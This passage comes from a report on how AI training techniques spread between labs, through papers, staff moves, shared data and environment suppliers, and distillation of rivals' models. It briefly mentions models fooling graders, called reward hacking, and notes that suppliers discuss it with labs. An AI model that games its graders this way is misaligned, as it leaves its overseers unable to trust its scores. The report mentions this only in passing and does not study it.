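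The rubric tree in QUEST comes from Mind2Web 2, a 2025 benchmark whose first author also worked on QUEST, so the method may have spread through that person as much as through the paper.

These records include only the borrowing that authors chose to acknowledge. A closed lab that reads SWE-smith and builds a private version leaves no citation. The dates therefore show when a technique was available and when an open project used it, but not when it first reached OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

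### Why some labs publish and others don't

Prime Intellect has a commercial reason to be open. It sells computing and was preparing a paid platform, so each new user of its free tools is a possible customer. Brown says the aim is to enlarge the pool of people who can do AI research, instead of competing for the few who already can. Environment suppliers such as Mercor and Fleet AI sit on OpenEnv's committee, presumably because a common format would let them sell the same product to more labs.

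A lab that already gives away its model weights loses little by publishing its sandbox software. Outsiders may find faults and add features, while the lab keeps its tasks private. University teams need to publish to get credit, and they need to release their data so that others can confirm their results.

A closed lab has more to lose from publishing its methods, because it sells access to a model whose advantage may lie in its training material. OpenAI left the training method and dataset construction out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

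The public supply of methods, software and research-scale tasks grew during 2026, but the tasks that train the strongest models stayed mostly private. QUEST, SETA, AgentENV and OpenForgeRL all appeared between May and July. DeepSeek became less open about task numbers, giving counts for V3.2 in December 2025 but none for V4.1-Flash nine months later, although it described the newer pipeline in more detail and published a separate paper on its sandboxes. Zeng and colleagues released only a subset of their 112,686 tasks in October.

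## What moves with staff and shared suppliers

Methods a lab keeps out of its papers can still reach rivals when employees change jobs or when one supplier works for several labs. These routes matter most for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which publish little about their training tasks.

### What a researcher can take to a new job

US law separates an employee's general skill from an employer's trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors don't know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A lab's private tasks, graders, training code and internal reports will usually qualify. A researcher who copies them before joining a rival risks a lawsuit and, in serious cases, prosecution.

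Researchers take their skill and judgement with them when they change labs. An engineer who has spent two years building coding environments, for example, can still spot a grader that a model will probably fool, guess how many attempts a hard task needs, and tell colleagues which problems to fix first.

It is less clear whether a researcher who changes labs may use what she remembers about which settings worked and which approaches failed. She can rely on a general sense of what works, but an exact recipe, such as the proportions of a mid-training mix, can be a trade secret even if she has it only in memory. The knowledge that an expensive approach fails can be one too. In practice, her old employer would struggle to prove that she had used such knowledge, since a competent team tries many settings anyway. Yet it can save her new employer a lot of time. DeepSeek published the two scheduling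 rules it dropped before it found one that worked, but rivals may learn of similar failures at a closed lab only from someone who worked there.

Most leading US labs are based in California, where non-compete agreements, which bar employees from working for a competitor for some time after they leave, are void. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code sets out this rule, and since 2024 it has also covered agreements signed in other states. California courts also refuse to block a move on the grounds that the new job would inevitably lead the employee to use the old employer's secrets, an argument some other states accept. A researcher can therefore leave one lab and immediately join a rival. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this freedom helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because knowledge moved with the engineers.

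China allows non-competes of up to two years for senior staff and people with access to secrets, as long as the employer pays them while the restriction lasts. English courts enforce a non-compete if its terms are reasonable. Where labs use such agreements, they can add months to the time a technique takes to reach another lab.

### Moves in 2025 and 2026

Meta recruited most aggressively. In a memo of 30 June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced a superintelligence lab and listed 11 new hires, several of whom had worked on reasoning models or post-training at OpenAI and Google. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had led OpenAI's work on synthetic data and became the lab's chief scientist in July. Meta also reportedly offered $250 million over four years to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up that trains agents to use computers. That figure appears in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, an essay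 by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security.

According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, several of Meta's prized recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI. Thinking Machines Lab, which published the on-policy distillation article, lost four of its co-founders within about a year. The latest to leave, Lilian Weng, reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve future AI.

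Many of the people in charge of training data in China also changed jobs between July and September 2026, according to *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), a survey of data chiefs at eight companies by the Chinese news site Huxiu.

| Person | Move | Date | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI to Meta | June 2025 | Led synthetic data at OpenAI |
| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines Lab to Meta | October 2025 | Co-founder |
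| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI to Tencent | Chief AI scientist from December 2025 | Agents; first author of τ-bench |
| Barret Zoph | Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI | January 2026 | Had earlier led post-training at OpenAI |
| Luke Metz | Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI | January 2026 | Co-founder |
| Chen Guanting | DeepSeek to Xiaohongshu | July 2026 | Now heads pre-training data |
| Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI (reported) | 2026 | Co-founder |

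Yao's career shows how one person can take expertise in environments directly from one company to another. He worked on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark released in 2024, and then at OpenAI. In September 2026 he took over Tencent's AI data department as well as its models. According to Huxiu, the purpose was to shorten the loop between evaluating a model and improving its data. This does not prove that Tencent now uses any particular OpenAI method.

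Good data on staff moves between labs are scarce. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. It also found that engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. These figures cover staff in general and date from before Meta's recruiting drive, so they don't measure how many people who build training pipelines have moved. But even at the highest of these retention rates, about one employee in five leaves within two years, and a single team member who joins a rival can bring along a technique that the whole team knows.

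A single hire may not be enough to transfer a technique. Schneier and Sanders cite research finding that papers by larger teams consistently have more impact, and they argue that companies overrate individual stars. Axios similarly says that research at AI labs depends on trust and on teams that have worked together for a long time. A new hire can tell Meta which kinds of synthetic data are worth making, but Meta still has to build the software and find people to run it. A company can get around this with a "reverse acquihire", hiring a start-up's key staff together without buying the start-up.

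The essay also notes that researchers accept salaries roughly 20% lower in industry jobs that allow them to publish than in similar jobs that forbid it. Secrecy therefore raises a closed lab's wage costs.

### Trade-secret suits

On 15 June 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the best-known lawsuit between two AI labs, in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing xAI's trade secrets by hiring xAI staff. She ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and that the judge did not allow another attempt.

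The judge assessed whether xAI's claims, if true, would make OpenAI liable. She found no plausible claim that OpenAI had knowingly obtained or used confidential information, but she did not decide whether any employee had taken anything. Her ruling means that a lab can't win against a rival just by showing that the rival hired someone who had access to secrets.

Apple alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI used internal Apple codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates, Axios reports. The allegations are still unproven. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Interviews are an obvious opportunity for know-how to leak, because the candidate wants to show expertise and the interviewer wants to hear about recent work.

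### Staff who become suppliers

Some researchers leave a lab to start a company that sells training material to many labs. Li Kuan worked on post-training and data synthesis at Alibaba in 2025, then founded UniPat, which makes evaluations and synthetic data. In September 2026 UniPat was reportedly about to raise $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba leading the round and Tencent taking part. Huxiu lists other new suppliers founded by people from ByteDance and MiniMax.

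A researcher who joins a rival helps one lab, but a supplier can use that researcher's experience for every customer. As investors, Alibaba and Tencent would each own part of a company that draws on the expertise of a former Alibaba employee.

American suppliers have similar ties. Bespoke Labs builds simulated companies, with codebases, support tickets and email, where agents practise long tasks. Its individual backers include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). There is no evidence that these backers pass on their employers' methods, but they presumably have a good idea of what labs will want to buy.

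### Who sells environments, and at what price

Labs can buy environments from specialised start-ups or from larger firms that used to sell mainly human-written and human-labelled data. In the SemiAnalysis report *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 of these start-ups in January 2026. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some build copies of websites, while others, such as Mechanize, focus on software engineering.

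The larger firms include Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing. One founder told Barber and Denain that their main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a big project faster than a lab could hire. They also connect more labs. *Surge AI*, an encyclopedia entry, lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic among Surge's customers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines Lab among Mercor's. Citing a financial document reported by The Information, the article puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that develop foundation models.

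Prices come from interviews and press reports because the contracts are private. The Chinese prices, from Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), are for recordings of people's work, which a lab can turn into tasks or use to train a model by imitation.

| Item | Usual price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
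| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Record of a user's actions, China | 1,000–3,000 yuan ($150–$440) | Huxiu |
| Record of a complete piece of work, China | About 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | Huxiu |

Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. At these prices, a well-funded lab can buy a large collection quickly. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies for training ChatGPT Agent, according to Kourabi and Patel. Two hundred copies at $20,000 each would cost $4 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

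Labs will also pay for raw material that nobody else has. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired defunct start-ups just to get a private code repository, which they can mine for tasks and plant bugs in. Rivals cannot build the same tasks from public code.

### What an exclusive contract protects

A supplier can sell a task to one lab exclusively or to several. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much. A $1,000 task would then cost $4,000 to $5,000, more than the $2,400 that Erdil and colleagues estimated a lab would spend on computing for it.

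Charging four or five times as much for exclusive rights to a task makes sense for a supplier that expects four or five labs to buy it, because the supplier earns about the same either way. For the buyer, the higher price is worth paying only if keeping the task from rivals matters more than getting four or five times as many non-exclusive tasks. A lab might pay for exclusivity on an unusual medical workflow, but not on another copy of a shopping site.

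An exclusivity agreement covers a particular environment, but it usually can't cover everything the supplier's engineers learned while building it. A supplier that has built an accounting system for one lab can build a different one for another lab faster and with fewer loopholes. The second lab benefits from the first lab's complaints without seeing the first lab's tasks.

Anthropic may have spread know-how in this way. Kourabi and Patel write that it is often the first customer of new environment companies, and that it gives them exclusive contracts and sometimes advice on building environments. They also believe that it requires suppliers in most domains to use particular sandbox frameworks. They name no source, and Anthropic is not known to have confirmed or denied these claims, so they should be treated as the analysts' belief. They suggest that Anthropic wants many companies to be able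 to build good environments so that competition lowers prices, which is plausible. But once the exclusive contracts end, those companies can offer their improved skills to Anthropic's rivals.

Founders' answers to Barber and Denain about pass rates and reward hacking show that suppliers know a lot about what labs need. Some of that knowledge must come from customers' feedback.

The people who write the tasks know much less. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows Katya, a Mercor contractor who joined several hundred people writing questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". The project ended abruptly, and Mercor soon offered her another. A contractor like her can use her skill at writing criteria on the next project, but can't tell anyone which lab ordered the work. Mercor can see the orders from all its customers.

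Larger suppliers are also buying specialised ones. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment builder that Mercor's chief executive had backed. Deeptune's methods now belong to a company that serves several competing labs. Suppliers also compete for staff, and Forbes saw messages in which a Mercor representative offered signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million.

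### Sales to Chinese labs

In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel wrote that they "think" Surge sells environments to the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai. They believe access to these environments played a huge part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Later reporting supports the general claim that American suppliers sell to Chinese labs, but not the claim about those two models. Moonshot had described making its own tool-use demonstrations for the earlier Kimi K2, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from bought material.

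Forbes reported in August that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, this second-hand estimate came from two data entrepreneurs, who based it on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter also reports that the supplier AfterQuery gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and that Tencent had drawn up a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that the sales include some RL environments, though nobody has estimated how many.

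Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's whole budget for core, high-end training data much lower, at 1 to 2 billion yuan (roughly $150 million to $300 million). Both estimates can be right only if much of the $500 million is spent on simpler work.

Mercor has confirmed that it has Chinese customers. They brought in about 2% of its second-quarter revenue, according to Roko's Basilisk, which would be at least $6 million if that quarter produced at least half of the $614 million. In December the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, two of Mercor's competitors, publicly criticised it for these sales. Mercor's chief executive put the share at under 1% and denied that Mercor helps customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers, according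 to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

US political pressure may stop suppliers from serving both American and Chinese labs. People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026) relays a New York Post report that four major suppliers work for both. In the same report, Representative Michael McCaul warned them to stop working for Chinese labs if they want US government contracts. If they stop, Chinese labs can turn to domestic suppliers such as UniPat, though Huxiu puts China's supplier market about half a year behind Silicon Valley's.

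Those suppliers vary in quality. In one case Huxiu describes, companies subcontracted a 5-million-yuan order several times, until workers were paid 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Only the first 5% of the items were carefully made, and the rest were padding. Large Chinese labs now test purchases by training a model with and without a supplier's data and comparing the results, and they permanently blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. Some suppliers also sell material closely related to public benchmarks. A lab that buys it can raise its scores without gaining much ability, which makes a rival's lead over it look smaller than it is.

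### How labs limit the leaks

In June 2025 Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, then one of the biggest data suppliers, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its superintelligence lab. Scale, which had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, had also worked for Meta's competitors. Kourabi and Patel write that several labs then mostly stopped using Scale because they didn't want Meta to see which data they demanded most. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave for a similar reason.

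The labs were protecting their orders as well as the finished data. A rival that learns of an order for thousands of tax accounting tasks can infer what a lab's next model is supposed to do, months before its release. The rival can then order similar tasks without copying any files. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, warns that foreign investors might also gain access to American labs' data by buying into a supplier. Hovde estimates that each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on such suppliers.

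A break-in at a supplier can expose a lab's work without anyone selling it. In March 2026 attackers got into Mercor through a supply-chain attack, by compromising something the company depended on. Huxiu reports that 4 terabytes of data leaked and that a class action followed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July, according to 茄子. It doesn't appear to be publicly known whether the stolen files included any lab's tasks or graders, but Meta's reaction suggests that it took the possibility seriously.

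Making environments in-house avoids some of these risks. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team and that xAI has hired its own tutors from the start.

Doing the work in-house also saves the supplier's margin. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, and its gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026. A lab that hired the same experts at the same rates would save at most a third of the price, and would have to pay its own managers and quality checkers. Even part of that saving is a lot of money for a lab that spends $1 billion a year, but secrecy is probably also an important reason to do the work in-house.

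ByteDance has instead moved to buying data on a large scale over the past year and a half, after relying mainly on its own apps and annotators. Huxiu attributes this partly to the shortage of public text and partly to a decision not to distill other companies' models, which left ByteDance needing another source of good examples. In August 2026 ByteDance put the buying and checking of data for the whole group under a new top-level department. The previous head of AI data, Fu Yue, left to start a company.

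## What labs learn from rivals' released models

A lab can also learn from a rival's released models, without hiring the rival's staff or sharing its suppliers. It can try to work out how the rival trained a model, train its own model on the rival model's answers, use the rival's model to grade attempts or write tasks, or train its own model inside the rival's scaffold. People often call most of these methods "distillation", which makes it hard to tell what a lab has gained.

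### Working out a method from a product

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model's accuracy rose with more RL and with more time to think, and published a few samples of the model's reasoning. It did not disclose the algorithm, tasks or graders. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through possible next steps, or that a second model graded each step. DeepSeek tried both ideas while developing R1, its own reasoning model, and listed them as unsuccessful in its January 2025 report. It got better results by grading only the final result and running RL for a long time. A lab that tried to infer the method from o1's behaviour could therefore easily get it wrong.

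Nathan Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, visited most of China's leading labs in spring 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he calls them "perfect fast-followers". In an interview, Shao's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, he said that their engineers see a proof of concept, such as o1 or a model that works well in Claude Code, and try to match it more cheaply.

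Some features are easy to see from outside but hard to trace to a method. Since December 2024, OpenAI has let developers choose how much effort a reasoning model spends. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a similar setting, an effort level *b* from 1 to 100. During RL, DeepSeek deducts points in proportion to the length of the reasoning, at a rate that falls as the effort level rises:

*k*(*b*) = *k*₀ exp(−(*b* − *b*ₘᵢₙ) / *τ*)

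Here *k*₀ is the rate at the lowest effort level used in training, *b*ₘᵢₙ, and *τ* controls how quickly the rate falls. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 raises the model's score on DeepSWE from 66.0% to 74.2%. A customer could measure that increase but couldn't work out the formula from it, because many other penalties would produce a similar increase. Rivals know the formula because DeepSeek published it.

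### Training on a rival's answers

The most direct way to copy a skill from a rival's model is to ask it many questions and fine-tune on the good answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that this had become mainstream industrial practice (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query many times.

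Training a model on a rival's answers copies style more easily than skill. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had hardly improved on tasks that the examples didn't cover. Examples that include the rival model's reasoning can pass on much more skill, as DeepSeek later showed with R1.

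Lambert thinks answers from rivals' models are most useful when a lab enters a new field. In his post *How distillation is used today*, he gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US labs are far ahead. A lab that is behind could start with a frontier model's answers, but it would still have to generate and filter more examples and run extensive RL.

A model trained on a rival's output can show signs of it. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's reasoning. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues propose measuring distillation by checking whether a model misidentifies itself in this way and how closely its answers resemble another model's. Neither sign proves deliberate copying, because the web already contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT and Claude.

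A lab that collects a rival model's answers doesn't get the rival's graders or environments. Closed labs' services also don't provide the full token probabilities that DeepSeek's form of on-policy distillation requires, so a lab can use that method only with its own models or open-weight ones.

### Imitation compared with RL

The R1 report includes an early comparison of imitation and RL. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by its own models, and fine-tuned an Alibaba base model with 32 billion parameters on them. It trained another copy of the same base model with RL alone for more than 10,000 steps. The fine-tuned model scored higher on every benchmark, including 72.6% against 47.0% on AIME 2024, the mathematics competition, and 57.2% against 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from imitating a stronger model than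 from RL alone, but that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more RL.

Two months later, Alibaba got a better result by combining the methods. All four models here started from Qwen2.5-32B:

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's RL model, January 2025 | RL alone | 47.0% |
| DAPO (ByteDance and Tsinghua University), March 2025 | RL alone, with a revised algorithm | 50% |
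| DeepSeek's distilled model, January 2025 | Imitation | 72.6% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba), March 2025 | Fine-tuning, then RL | 79.5% |

QwQ-32B almost matched R1's 79.8% on AIME with about a twentieth of the parameters. Alibaba didn't disclose how much computing it used or where its fine-tuning examples came from, so this isn't a controlled comparison. DeepScaleR, from a Berkeley team, is a cleaner test. The team took DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters and added RL on about 40,000 mathematics problems, which raised its AIME score from 28.8% to 43.1%. RL can therefore work well on a very small model that has first been trained to imitate a stronger one.

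Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua suggested a reason in April 2025. They gave models of 7 to 32 billion parameters many attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. On one set of science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points after 128 attempts. RL mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, whereas distilled models could solve problems that their base models couldn't.

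Other results are less clear-cut. When Alibaba compared RL with on-policy distillation for Qwen3, it measured the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The share stayed at 90.0% after RL and rose to 93.3% after distillation, a difference of one problem out of 30. NVIDIA ran RL on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, and the model learned to solve some kinds of task that it had previously failed on every attempt. The limit that Yue and colleagues found may be partly due to short training.

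Imitation can also fail badly when conditions change. Chu and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to follow a route with compass directions, then tested it with "left" and "right". RL raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while further fine-tuning on examples cut it to 1.3%. The drop was so large partly because every example used compass directions.

In *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kyle Corbitt, who leads a training team at the cloud company CoreWeave, offers an explanation for why a model forgets less of its earlier training under RL than under fine-tuning. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards every word of the teacher's answer, even where the model's own wording would have been fine. RL trains on text the model wrote itself and tends to change only what affects the result.

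The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. In June 2025, the OpenThoughts project found that a 7-billion-parameter student model performed better when trained on outputs from QwQ-32B than on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, even though R1 scored higher on some of the same benchmarks. Trained on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B, the student scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points above DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. A lab trying to match a closed model may therefore learn more from a free open-weight model than from the closed model itself.

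The 2026 agent experiments, such as WorkFactory, LegoEnv and the RL study of Kimi K2.7 Code, used different models and tasks, so they don't settle the question.

### Rival models as graders and task writers

A lab can have its own model write answers and a rival's model score them, then train on the scores. The lab's model learns the rival model's standard for a good answer, including its biases, without copying its wording. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude this way, having it grade answers against rubrics so that it worked as a reward model for RL.

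Corbitt thinks this practice matters more than imitation. Lambert disagrees, arguing that models make unreliable graders and that the strongest ones cost too much to use at that scale. In DeepSeek's case, the published numbers support Lambert's view. Anthropic counted just over 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek for all purposes. A batch of 500 tasks with 64 attempts each needs 32,000 grades, so the exchanges would have covered fewer than five batches even if all of them had been used for grading. But DeepSeek could have used a small number of grades to train its own grader, as Lambert also suggests.

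Having a rival's model write tasks takes far fewer queries than having it grade attempts. Anthropic says that some labs aim to have Claude generate tens of thousands of tasks for RL, a number comparable to the 85,267 tasks DeepSeek reported for V3.2. These labs don't get Anthropic's own tasks this way, and they still have to build the environments, check the graders and measure their own models' pass rates.

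### Training inside Claude Code

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with RL in several versions of Anthropic's Claude Code at once, and also in a mixture of two outside scaffolds, OpenCode and Pi, and two modes of its own. The sandbox runs the scaffold and its tools, and a separate container converts each attempt into a common format so that the training software doesn't have to handle each scaffold differently. Scores on DeepSWE kept rising with more RL, both in the Claude Code versions and in the mixture. DeepSeek then merged the weights of models from different runs and trained the merged model further.

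DeepSeek's own model writes the attempts, so this training doesn't need Claude's answers. The model learns Anthropic's conventions, and training in several versions presumably keeps it from depending on details that may change in the next release.

| Scaffold | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek's own, minimal mode | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
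| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

DeepSeek doesn't name OpenAI's Codex among the scaffolds it used for this training, yet the model did about as well in Codex as in OpenCode. That suggests the training carries over to other scaffolds, though DeepSeek doesn't compare the model with a version trained without it. The training has a clear commercial benefit, because programmers who already use Claude Code can switch to a DeepSeek model without changing their tools. But Claude Code contains none of the tasks or graders that Anthropic used to train Claude, so DeepSeek had to supply its own.

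Labs also use Claude for ordinary programming. All the Chinese researchers Lambert asked about their tools mentioned building with Claude, even though Anthropic doesn't offer it in China. Its help with programming can speed up work on a training pipeline even if none of its output goes into the training data.

### The dispute over Chinese labs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic attributed the activity to the three labs mainly through account and network data, which it didn't publish. The last column below is based on Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

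| Lab | Exchanges | Main skills targeted | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | 130–325 billion |

For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, concludes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the combined Moonshot and MiniMax data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's use would have had a negligible effect. Anthropic counted only the traffic it detected on its own models.

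OpenAI had made similar accusations when DeepSeek released R1. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages containing text by OpenAI's models, but denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

In September 2026, US security agencies went further than Anthropic. Their joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list and called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies write that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 on output from models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek models, but the dates as written can't be right.

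They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, only about five weeks before the first previews of K3, and Lambert thinks the data probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot could have collected the data and added it late in training without gaining much.

When US officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, a US official told Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from an academic centre at Fudan University in China, argues that Washington is recasting an accepted industry practice as theft.

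A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert found reasons to side with those two during his visits. Researchers told him that they often build their own RL environments because they find China's data suppliers poor, and that the shortage of Nvidia chips limits them most. RL also needs huge numbers of attempts by the lab's own model, which no rival can supply. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren Millidge similarly argues that frontier models' output gives reasoning training an efficient start but isn't the primary driver of Chinese progress.

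This evidence has gaps. Lambert didn't get to visit DeepSeek, and public-relations staff often attended his meetings. His own team also relies on synthetic data from other developers' models, so a broad ban would hurt him. He told Shao that the biggest unknown is how often Chinese labs break into hidden reasoning instead of paying for answers. Still, Washington's stronger claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek, unless most of the copying went undetected or involved other companies' models.

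US companies also learn from Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on them. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investor Sequoia Capital, Thinking Machines Lab used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. Moonshot's open release made this legal, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to train competitors.

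### Defences against copying

OpenAI has hidden o1's full reasoning since launch, and Google later stopped showing Gemini's. A rival that sees only the final answer has much less to imitate, though Anthropic reports that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Hiding reasoning also protects a lab less when good open-weight models show theirs. R1's licence allows developers to train other models on its output. A rival therefore needs a closed US model mainly for skills that open models still lack.

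Terms of use give a company grounds to close an account, but Lambert knows of no action against any smaller model builder for training on a rival's output. Anthropic has therefore added software to flag suspicious patterns of use, tightened checks on some kinds of account, and begun sharing information with other labs and cloud companies. It is also developing ways to make Claude's output less useful for training without making it worse for ordinary customers. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, but a customer flagged by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why.

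There is little evidence that these measures slow anyone down. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't say whether its response delayed or weakened MiniMax's model. If the agencies are right that Moonshot collected data from Fable 5, it did so months after Anthropic announced its stronger controls.

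Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects copied abilities to prove fragile as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that the government's plan will worry Chinese labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback. It also expects a cut-off to hurt independent labs more than large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have their own valuable data.

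## How long leads have lasted

The time between two labs' releases is easy to calculate, but it isn't the same as the lag. If the first lab had a technique working *d*₁ days before it released a model that used it, and the second lab had it working *d*₂ days before its own release, then

lag = (days between the two releases) + *d*₁ − *d*₂

Labs rarely disclose *d*₁ or *d*₂. For reasoning trained by RL and for automated environment building, there is at least some evidence about both.

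### Reasoning trained by RL

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a description of the method, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. Several other labs released their first reasoning models in the same few months.

| Model | Developer | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
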